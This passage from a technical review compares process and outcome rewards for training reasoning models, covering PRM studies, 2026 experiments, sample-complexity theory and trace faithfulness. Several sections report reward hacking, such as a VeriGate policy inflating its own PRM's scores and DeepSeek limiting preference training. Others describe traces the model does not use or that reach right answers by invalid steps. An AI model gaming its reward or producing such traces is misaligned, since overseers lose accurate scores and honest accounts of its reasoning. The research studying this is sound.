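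They never trained the policy on the resulting scores. They tested each scorer by having it choose one solution from many and checking that solution's final answer. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of the probabilities it gave to each step being correct. On the 500 held-out problems that became MATH-500, its choices were right 78.2% of the time. They also tried recent exam questions that the models couldn't have seen in pre-training, with 100 solutions to choose from:

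| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, and was ahead overall only because of the AMC competition problems.

The ORM and PRM were trained on different solutions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the label type. The ORM had 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the PRM. The PRM's data consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, which are more informative to label. In a separate test, choosing solutions this way made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

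Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three series of scorers on identical solutions:

- One learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step.
- One learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution.
- One learned from whether the final answer was right.

This experiment separates the granularity of the feedback from its source, and both mattered. Scorers trained on the PRM's verdicts did significantly better when they received a verdict for each step instead of one for the whole solution. Among the scorers trained on whole-solution labels, those that used the PRM's verdict beat those that used the answer check, probably because the PRM could reject right answers with faulty reasoning. The experiment had no scorer trained on automatic step labels, which would have completed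 the comparison.

The benefit of granularity comes from wrong solutions. If a solution is correct throughout, both kinds of label convey the same thing. If it's wrong, a step label also shows where it went wrong. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error somewhere, so learning that there is one adds little. (Theorems on sample size make this argument more exact.)

Human marks reflect more than the correctness of each step. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer, and a step had to make progress as well as be correct to earn a positive mark. Early in the project, labellers could build a solution by choosing among suggested steps. They often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but barely advanced the solution. Rewarding correctness alone would encourage a model to produce similar runs.

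### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The 1.2-point gap that people usually quote from Uesato and colleagues is between two ways of training a policy, whereas Lightman and colleagues compared two scorers. The nearest equivalent in the earlier study is the comparison between its ORM and PRM, with errors of 14.8% and 14.1%. That 0.7-point advantage still looks much smaller than the nine points Lightman and colleagues found on recent exams.

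Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Uesato and colleagues mainly to the amount of supervision, since they had about 80 times as many step labels. In their small-scale experiment, step supervision did better than outcome supervision when the amounts were equal, but a little step supervision did only about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues had compared. Their harder problems probably contributed too, because harder problems lead to more wrong solutions whose errors need to be located.

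The studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their results don't show how many of those solutions had sound steps. A scorer that chooses well among solutions from a fixed policy may also do badly once the policy is trained to maximize its scores. Uesato and colleagues did train a policy on PRM scores, but only for a few rounds, and the error rates were about the same as with ORM scores.

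### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning models and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. It also cites reward hacking, the need to retrain the scorer, and the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning and determining whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor to judge steps reliably, and human labels don't scale.

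DeepSeek also guarded against reward hacking when training DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, which have no answer key. It used learned preference scores for these requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the scores could lead to hacking. DeepSeek did reward the trace directly when a simple rule could score it. To stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages, it rewarded the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

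*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble, with a long series of failed attempts to supervise steps in linear algebra and logical inference. The researchers split traces into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language model as judge, by matching the values of intermediate variables, and by entropy. None of these methods gave a useful signal at any of three model sizes. Plausible scoring rules also had to be quite different for algebra and logic, which supports DeepSeek's doubts about a general definition of a correct step.

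Several studies from 2026 try to avoid these problems by narrowing the task or limiting the scorer's role.

### Matching steps to a reference solution

GSM8K comes with worked solutions, so a rule can score the steps without a learned model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO and rewarded the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. A penalty applied to traces more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They mixed this reward with the usual answer check in different proportions:

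| Share of reward from steps | Accuracy | Valid traces, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% | 49.30% | – |
| 50% | 57.40% | – |
| 90% | 61.10% | 60% |
| 100% | 63.73% | 22% |

Rewarding only steps raised accuracy by ten points, which is too large a gain to be due to chance on 1,319 test questions. The reward averages the step matches into a single score, which GRPO applies to every token of the trace, so the gain isn't evidence about the granularity of the reward, despite the title. The step reward differs from the answer reward in its source and in giving partial credit. It probably also contains much of the answer reward, since the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer.

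The model trained only on steps produced valid traces about half as often as the model trained only on answers, although according to the abstract, process rewards improved validity. Its traces were also much longer than the reference solutions, despite the penalty, and often contradicted themselves. A smaller share of its steps matched the reference (64% against 77%), even though its training rewarded matching steps. The sample of 45 questions is small, but it does not support the idea that rewarding steps separately makes the whole trace sound. The model trained on a mixture of the two rewards, with 10% from answers, had the highest share of valid traces.

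### Using the scorer only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (2026) uses ordinary GRPO with an answer check, and has a PRM score the steps only when every rollout in a group fails that check. Each step's advantage then depends on the sum of its own score and those of later steps, as in the formula above, except that *VeriGate* normalises after summing.

Step-level scores could help on many problems. Before training, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model failed every rollout on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and a 7B model did so on 41.7%.

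The abstract reports improvements in average accuracy of about 20% and 12%. These are averages of relative gains, which are large on benchmarks where the models score poorly. In percentage points, the average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for the 7B model. On AIME, the 7B model solved three problems out of 30 instead of two, a relative gain of 50%.

The comparisons on the 1.5B model are more informative than the headline figures:

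| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO (a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO) | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per trace, no answer check | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per trace, only when every rollout fails | 26.7% |
| PRM scores on steps, no answer check | 21.7% |
| PRM scores on steps, only when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

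Replacing the answer check with PRM scores did serious damage, as DeepSeek would have predicted. In one test, a policy trained this way received an average score of 0.51 from its own PRM and 0.03 from a different one, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies had similarly low accuracy, so the first had learned to raise its own PRM's scores specifically. The damage from reward hacking varies, however, since the same replacement at 7B lowered average accuracy by only about one point.

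Restricting the PRM to failed groups prevented most of the damage. With that restriction, scoring steps instead of whole traces added 1.1 points. VeriGate leads Dr. GRPO, which uses no step supervision, by only 1.2 points.

*VeriGate* also includes a proof that the policy can't benefit from a trick that shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a question equally. The proof doesn't cover a trick that raises every individual step score by the same amount. The sums would then rise most where the most steps remained, so long traces would benefit.

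### Having a proof checker mark parts of the trace

A response's style can't affect a formal checker's result the way it can affect a neural scorer's rating. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean on logic problems in which the model must decide whether a claim is true, false or undetermined given some premises. Each response argues all three possibilities in separate sections. Lean checks the proof that the claim is true and the proof that it is false. Each section gets its own advantage, in addition to one for the whole response.

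This goes some way towards meeting DeepSeek's objections, since the format defines the parts and Lean judges the proofs. On average over six benchmarks, the full system beat the strongest alternative by 1.83 points with Qwen3-8B, 6.39 with Qwen3-4B and 5.00 with Llama-3.1-8B. But the system does more than train on section scores, and most of its improvement comes from elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy developed as follows:

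| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems in ordinary language, no training | 80.70% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.00% |
| Translated, GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translated, GRPO with answer and format rewards | 92.70% |
| Translated, GRPO with separate section rewards added | 93.67% |
| The same, with Lean-guided repairs at test time | 96.53% |

The section rewards added 0.97 percentage points, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Translating the problems and having the model repair its proofs using Lean's error messages each helped more.

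An experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates the effect of granularity better than any other result here, because it kept the section rewards the same and changed only which text received them. Accuracy was 93.67% when each reward went to its own section and 90.76% when it went to the whole response. Misplaced rewards lowered accuracy further, to 86.86% when they went to random stretches of text and 72.75% when the rewards for the "true" and "false" sections were swapped.

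The feedback is still coarser than a mark on each step, because Lean accepts or rejects each proof as a whole. Part of each section's reward also depends on the known answer, so the feedback doesn't come only from the steps. The method needs problems that translate into Lean, and Chen and colleagues kept only those whose translations passed Lean's checks. The test questions therefore leave out the cases where the method would have the most trouble.

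All of these 2026 experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion. Palandye and colleagues also trained for fewer updates, 580 compared with DeepSeek's 10,400. A longer run gives a policy more time to learn to exploit a scorer's weaknesses, so DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking is still largely untested at the scale of R1-Zero.

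## How much more a learner gets from seeing the steps

Outcome supervision gives a single pass-or-fail reward to a rollout that can be thousands of tokens long, which suggests that a model learns far more slowly from it than from feedback on the steps. The measured gains from step labels vary too much to confirm this, but researchers can use theory to estimate how large the difference could be and what it depends on.

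### Bits per rollout

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass-or-fail mark can convey. If a rollout passes with probability p, the mark carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information on average, which it reaches at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits because it is so unexpected, but 99% of rollouts fail, and a fail carries only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits, so a hundred rollouts on such a question convey about as much as eight rollouts on a question with a 50% pass rate. By this count, the marks on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts held at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

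In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described this kind of training as "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objected that it reinforces every token of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. As the policy gradient calculation showed, averaging over many rollouts corrects this for wrong turns that lower the pass rate.

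*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI governance group, compares how much information a model gets from pre-training and from pass-or-fail marks on its attempts. In pre-training, picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that already predicts text well learns perhaps 3 bits from each new token. A pass-or-fail mark gives at most one bit for the whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 bits per token for an agent's attempt of a million tokens.

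The essay calls these figures ceilings. A model may not absorb everything it receives, partial credit would raise the limit, and much of the text on the internet isn't worth learning. Counting bits also ignores what the bits are about. A coin-flip reward delivers one bit per rollout, but that bit carries information only about the coin. Similarly, each mark on the hardest arrow-following problems of Ran-Milo and colleagues carried almost a full bit, but next to no information about the steps.

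The number of bits a learner needs also depends on what it has already learned. Twenty bits are enough to pick one rule out of a million. If pre-training has narrowed the possibilities to about a million rules, even a signal that carries very little information could be enough.

### Learning from an expert, with and without the steps

Learning theorists study how many examples a learner needs, given the set of rules it has to choose from. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) applies this question to reasoning. In the paper's model, an expert produces each token by applying the same rule to the text so far, as a language model uses the same parameters for every token. Applying the rule T times to a prompt produces a chain of T tokens, and the last token is the answer.

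The learner is given a class F of possible rules that includes the expert's. It trains on prompts paired with either the expert's whole chains or only their final tokens. In both cases, the goal is to predict the final token on new prompts with an error rate below some ε.

If F is finite, the length of the chain makes no difference to the guarantee, even for a learner that sees only answers. Joshi and colleagues prove that in both settings

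(2/ε) · (log |F| + log(1/δ))

examples are enough, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a million possible rules, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3,400 examples. The reason is simple. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of prompts agrees with each training answer at most 99% of the time, so it is very unlikely to agree with thousands of them.

A neural network with finite-precision parameters also belongs to a finite class, but log |F| grows with the number of parameters, and the bound becomes too large to be informative. Theorists therefore often use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of prompts for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a class of VC dimension d, Joshi and colleagues showed that a learner that sees only answers needs at most on the order of d·T examples, and that some classes require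 that many. If the learner sees the chains, on the order of d·log T examples are enough.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) remove the remaining dependence on the length T from the number of examples a learner needs when it sees chains. When it sees only answers, the number can grow with T at practically any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class.

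Their proof starts from a class that is easy to work through by hand. The expert has a secret, endless sequence of bits. If the prompt matches the beginning of the sequence, the expert continues it, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the sequence begins 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the chains have three tokens:

| Prompt | Expert's chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
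| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Each answer reveals one bit of the sequence, and knowing one answer doesn't help with the others. But the chain for the longest prompt is 1, 0, 1, which contains the answers to all three prompts.

When training draws at random from 1,000 such prompts with chains of 1,000 tokens, a learner that sees only answers needs about 2,300 examples to see the answers to 90% of the prompts. A learner that sees chains also gets the answers to all shorter prompts with each one, so on average nine examples are enough. Nine would also be enough for a million prompts with chains of a million tokens.

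The number of examples grows more slowly when only some bits of the sequence can vary. A learner that sees only answers needs a number of examples that grows with how many variable bits fit into a stretch of length T. For example, if those bits are spaced like the square numbers, the growth is proportional to √T. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single number computed from a class, such as the VC dimension, can both identify the classes with slower-than-linear growth and usefully bound that growth.

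Their bound for learning from chains includes a second dimension of the class that can be exponentially larger than d. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, remove this factor by training several predictors on random resamples of the chains and having them vote on every token. The vote is right at all T steps if a majority of predictors is right at each step, even if every predictor is wrong at some step. For binary tokens, learning to produce a long chain then takes at most a constant factor more examples than learning to produce one token.

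These results describe the worst case within a class, and the advantage of seeing chains can disappear. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count the mistakes a learner makes when an adversary picks the prompts one at a time. The worst-case number of mistakes again doesn't depend on the length of the chain when the learner sees the chains, but it can grow as fast as the logarithm of that length when the learner sees only the answers. For linear thresholds, however, where each new bit depends on whether a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold, the number of mistakes is on the order of d² with either kind of feedback.

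### How informative a chain is

Whether a chain helps depends on how well it exposes wrong rules. Suppose the ticket problem instead asks whether a family has enough money for its trip, and a learner is considering a wrong rule that always leaves out the return journey. On one-way trips, this rule produces the same steps and answer as the correct rule. On round trips, its steps are wrong but its answer is usually right, because most families can afford either both journeys or neither.

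Suppose the wrong rule gives a different answer from the correct rule on 5% of questions and a different chain on 60%. After the learner sees ten examples with answers only, the wrong rule has a 60% chance of fitting all of them (0.95¹⁰). After ten examples with chains, the chance is about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰).

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a general measure. The chain-of-thought information between two rules is

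I = −log(probability that both the chains and the answers match on a random prompt)

In the example, the value of I is −log 0.4, or 0.92. With the answers alone, it would be −log 0.95, or 0.05, so one chain does as much to rule out this mistake as about 18 answers. For a whole class of rules, the measure is the lowest value of I among those whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The number of examples the learner needs is then about log |F| divided by this value, instead of log |F| divided by ε.

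The measure is never smaller than ε, so seeing chains can't hurt the learner as long as the expert's rule is in the class. A chain that has nothing to do with the answer doesn't help, while a chain of T independent answers to other questions is as informative as T answers.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on two small problems, and the benefit of seeing the steps was roughly a hundred times larger in one than in the other. The first problem used finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string and then accept or reject it. The sequence of states served as the chain. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that chains would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and simulations found a reduction of between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the chain. The second problem used linear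 thresholds applied to the last 8 bits for 16 steps. There the measure predicted a sixfold reduction, and the simulations found about a fivefold one.

Chains can also be harmful if no rule in the class reproduces them. Altabaa and colleagues give a case where some rule in the class gets every answer right but no rule ever matches the expert's chain. A learner that tries to match the chains then has no basis for choosing the good rule over any other, and would do better to train on the answers alone.

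### One total or a score for every step

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, where they argue that learning from outcomes is not much harder statistically than learning from step rewards.

The learner has a collection of attempts that some earlier policy produced, each with H steps. Every step has a reward, and the rewards for an attempt add up to its total. With process supervision, the learner receives each step's reward, while with outcome supervision it receives only the total. It can still estimate the step rewards from the totals by finding a reward function whose values over each attempt add up as closely as possible to the observed total. Any method designed for step rewards can then use these estimates.

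Errors in the reward estimates for individual steps may cancel. If one step's estimated reward is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the total will be right for every recorded attempt that contains both. But if a new policy takes the first step without the second, its estimated total reward will be wrong.

Jia and colleagues prove that for a new policy the error in the estimated average total is at most on the order of

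H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of recorded attempts, R is the set of possible reward functions and δ is the chance of failure. C measures coverage. For every situation (state) and every action in it, one compares how often the new policy gets there and takes that action with how often the earlier policy did. C is the largest of these ratios, and the guarantee is useful only if it is small.

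This is a much weaker requirement than having the data cover whole attempts. Suppose each attempt has 20 steps, each step is a choice between left and right, and the state is just the step number. The earlier policy chose at random, and the new one always goes left. At each step the new policy goes left twice as often as the earlier one, so C is 2. But it produces the sequence of 20 lefts about a million times as often.

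The proof depends on many attempts passing through the same state by different routes. Suppose the estimated rewards are 0.3 too high along one route into a state and 0.3 too low along another. For the totals to be correct, the estimates for the rest of the attempt would have to be 0.3 too low after the first route and 0.3 too high after the second. But what happens after a state doesn't depend on how an attempt reached it, so the data contain both endings after both routes. Some totals would therefore be off by 0.6, and the estimates would not fit the data closely.

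So at any state that appears often in the data, the accumulated error must be nearly the same whichever route led to it, and the error from there to the end must nearly cancel it. A new policy that mostly visits the same states can't build up a large error, even if it combines familiar steps into new sequences. The individual step rewards may still be wrong, but only in ways that hardly affect the totals.

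"Not much harder" here means harder by at most a power of H. The bound on the number of attempts needed grows as H³, which is a million when each attempt has 100 steps. The number actually needed may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a difference between outcome and step supervision that would matter in practice.

The coverage condition also fits language models poorly. A language model's state is usually all the text so far, so two different routes never lead to the same state. "4×3=12" and "4+4+4=12" both establish the one-way fare, but they are different texts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when actions are tokens, their condition essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts. C can then be astronomically large, and because the worst-case guarantees for step rewards also depend on C, neither kind of feedback comes with a useful guarantee. The result would be more relevant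 to language models if there were evidence that they treat different texts with the same content as nearly the same state.

A second theorem in the same paper does apply to text. It concerns step rewards based on pass rates, like the automatic labels in the previous section. Rewarding each step by the change it makes to the pass rate leaves the best policy unchanged, because in text the changes along a rollout add up to the final result minus the starting pass rate, and the starting pass rate is fixed. Rewarding each step by the pass rate itself can favour a worse policy.

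### Why the two results are compatible

The theorems don't conflict, because they vary different things.

| | Joshi, Hanneke and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose steps | An expert's | Those of the policy that made the attempts |
| Whether the learner sees the steps | Only in one of the two settings | Always |
| What the richer feedback adds | The expert's whole chain | How the total divides among the steps |
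| Nearest equivalent for language models | Fine-tuning on worked solutions instead of answers | Step rewards instead of outcome rewards |

The secret bit sequence shows how both can be true. An expert's chain reveals many answers, so the learner gains a lot from seeing it. But if the learner writes its own chain and its score depends only on the last bit, the reward for every earlier bit is 0, so seeing the rewards separately gives it no more information than seeing the total.

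RLVR resembles the right-hand column because the model always sees its own steps, but the limits on learning from answers also apply to it. A learner with the answer key could work out the verdict on any attempt, so one that gets only verdicts can't learn from fewer questions. On the bit sequence with 1,000 prompts, RLVR from scratch would therefore need at least as many questions as training directly on the answers, no matter how many rollouts it used per question.

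The theorem is about how finely one divides a given score, so it doesn't cover human marks on steps. In the model of Jia and colleagues, step rewards are parts of the outcome reward, so they can't contain a judgement that the outcome reward lacks. A person who marks the false claim in trace B as wrong is applying a different standard from the answer key's, and the theorem doesn't imply that such marks are redundant.

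### Exploration and computation

Jia and colleagues assume that someone has already collected attempts with good coverage, but in RLVR the policy has to produce its own. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that explore for themselves. Their algorithm learns from outcome rewards alone, using a number of attempts that grows as H³/ε², provided that a single distribution over states and actions could cover every policy the learner might try.

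They also construct a problem where outcome rewards fail badly. It has only two steps, and the learner knows in advance how its actions lead from one state to the next. A learner that sees a reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts, where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function and ε is the allowed error, but one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. Each step's reward has a simple mathematical form that makes it easy to learn, and the learner loses that advantage when it sees only the sum.

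The need to explore also causes problems for a learner that estimates the step rewards first and then chooses a policy. Chen and colleagues show that such a learner can get stuck in a region where it learns nothing new from its attempts, and in the worst case it never recovers. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future success together, but the optimisation it requires is generally impractical.

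These counts of examples and attempts leave out computing time, where seeing an expert's steps may matter most. For linear thresholds over d bits, Joshi and colleagues show that on the order of d² examples contain enough information to learn the task even without chains. With chains, every token gives a separate inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all. Without chains, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably do better than guessing, assuming that certain simple circuits are hard to learn. That assumption would follow, for example, from the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

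The hardness result covers every method of learning from answers, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues proved exponential training time only for policy gradients without easy examples. The hardness result also applies to RLVR, because an efficient RLVR run would be an efficient way to learn from the answer key. But it assumes that the learner knows only the rule's general form at the start. A pre-trained model has already been trained on many worked solutions, and none of these theorems measures how much that reduces the difficulty.

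## Whether traces trained on answers are sound and used

The theorems in the previous section concern how quickly a learner comes to give right answers. They leave open what it writes on the way. Someone who reads a trace usually hopes that it is:

- **Valid:** every step is correct and follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
- **Used:** the model's answer depends on the trace.
- **Sufficient:** a reader who saw the trace but not the question could work out the answer.

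Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that researchers should measure whether a trace is valid separately from whether the model uses it, which they call "faithfulness". To test faithfulness, they suggest changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. To test validity, they prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, to judging whether the trace looks plausible.

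A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two, as these invented cases for the ticket problem show.

| Trace | What the model would answer without it | Valid | Used | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Each of the 3 people needs a ticket out and a ticket back" | 24 | Yes | No | No, the price is missing |
| "blue blue", a private code | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| "there are 3×2=6 people", 6×4=24 | 24 | No | No | Yes |

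The text of a trace alone doesn't show whether the model used it to reach its answer, because the same words can determine one model's answer and have no effect on another's.

### Measuring use and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues follow use and sufficiency through RLVR training. Their measure of use is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives the answer it gave after the full trace of T tokens. Then

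CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a trace has ten tokens, and the probability of answering 24 is near 0 after each of the first six and near 1 from then on. The CIR is then about 0.6. If the probability is near 1 from the start, the CIR is near 0.

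Cutting a trace short removes both its content and the extra computation the model does while writing it, so a high CIR doesn't prove that the meaning of the steps matters.

The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as the reader. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace t, which leaves t′, and ask the reader to follow t′ to an answer, once with the question q and once without it:

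SR = 1 if the reader's answer from (q, t′) equals its answer from t′ alone, and 0 otherwise

This test is lenient because it compares the reader's two answers only with each other, so neither has to be correct. Trace B should pass, since a reader who sees "6×4" can finish the calculation without knowing that there were only 3 people. Neither CIR nor SR measures validity.

### What happened on forty tasks

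Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. They used GRPO with an outcome reward, 8 rollouts per question and 20,000 questions per task.

| | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it fell during training | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between starting and final value | 0.40 | 0.62 |
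| Correlation of its change with the gain in accuracy | 0.17, not significant | 0.57 |

Training on answers made the model rely less on its traces (lower CIR) on nearly half of the tasks, and made the traces less sufficient (lower SR) on slightly fewer. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote anything. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where it improved by less, SR fell on 63% of tasks.

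Some of the traces had almost no content by the end of training. On a small sudoku, the model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and square contained each digit once, and then gave its answer. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

The researchers suspected that the model didn't need a trace on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, so they trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On those tasks, the models that answered immediately did better by 5.3 points on average, but on the other tasks, the models that reasoned first did better by 18 points.

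The policy gradient offers an explanation. If the model answers equally well whatever trace it writes first, no step changes the pass rate, so every step has an advantage of 0. On average, the outcome reward then does nothing to preserve or improve the trace.

### Two remedies, neither aimed at validity

The first remedy is a little supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near 0, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning but not on the answers. These are approximate values after the reinforcement learning that followed:

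| Worked solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples helped, probably because they showed the model what kind of trace to write, and reinforcement learning could then improve on those traces.

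The second remedy adds the trace's CIR or SR to the outcome reward and needs no worked solutions. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could earn a high SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored traces after removing any paraphrase of the question. Most of the improvement remained. A policy can also inflate CIR by becoming worse at answering from an unfinished trace.

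Neither added reward depends on whether the steps are right, and some of the resulting traces are plainly wrong. One model trained with the SR reward was asked for the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated that each of the two possible patterns would take 10 swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1.

The main results come from one 3B model, and the researchers chose the tasks partly by how well that model already did on them. Many of the tasks are mechanical exercises, such as rotating a grid of numbers, that a network may be able to do without writing out any steps. More tasks ended with a high SR with the 7B model than with the 3B model, though some still had a CIR close to 0. The 1.5B model did worse than the 3B model.

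The same training on the hardest problems in MATH gave a much better result. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But the trace the researchers print as an example of the improvement is invalid. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with area 4.5. The trained model treats the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area also happens to be 4.5.

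### Counting only right answers with correct traces

The more favourable evidence about validity comes from Wen and colleagues, whose theorem on correct and incorrect traces was covered in the policy gradient discussion. Their experiments address a dispute over pass@K. Models trained with RLVR usually beat their base models at K = 1, but on mathematics the base model often catches up when the number of attempts K is large. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

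Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's late successes are lucky. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of at least one hit in 1,024 attempts. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet that standard, the estimate for a question is

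CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on AIME 2024 and 2025 when measured by ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set, perhaps because the base model could already solve those problems properly. The trained model showed no improvement on a benchmark with many physics questions.

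One of the base model's lucky answers was to a question about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, contradicting the question, but it still reached the right answer, 480.

The weak point is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that read each trace three times. The researchers reported results for traces approved in at least one reading, in most readings and in all three. Repeated readings reduce random mistakes but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. However, the researchers checked by hand many cases in which the judge had rejected the traces behind all of the base model's correct answers, and they agreed with its objections.

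Wen and colleagues' theorem assumes that correct traces lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do. They accept that this assumption can fail when pre-training has left the model with a false belief that happens to produce right answers. Training would then reinforce that belief.

In their own training run, the share of right answers with correct traces rose from the first updates onwards. After 400 steps, the model answered many of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median such question only about 70% of the right answers had a correct trace. When every answer to a question is right, outcome-only GRPO has no signal for correcting the other 30%.

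Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from successive stages of the run. Copies trained on later traces generally scored higher on AIME, even when the judge had found errors in those traces, so an invalid trace can evidently still be good training material.

### Coherence is a weaker standard

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and looked for errors in its traces. They call a trace coherent if it contains no false premise, misapplied rule, arithmetic slip or formatting error. They require a valid trace to be coherent, but don't assume that a coherent trace is valid, because a trace with no detectable local errors may still not prove its conclusion.

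On problems only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the base model. On problems both models solved, up to 96% of the trained model's solutions were coherent, a higher share than the base model's. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes traces more coherent but does not ensure that they are valid.

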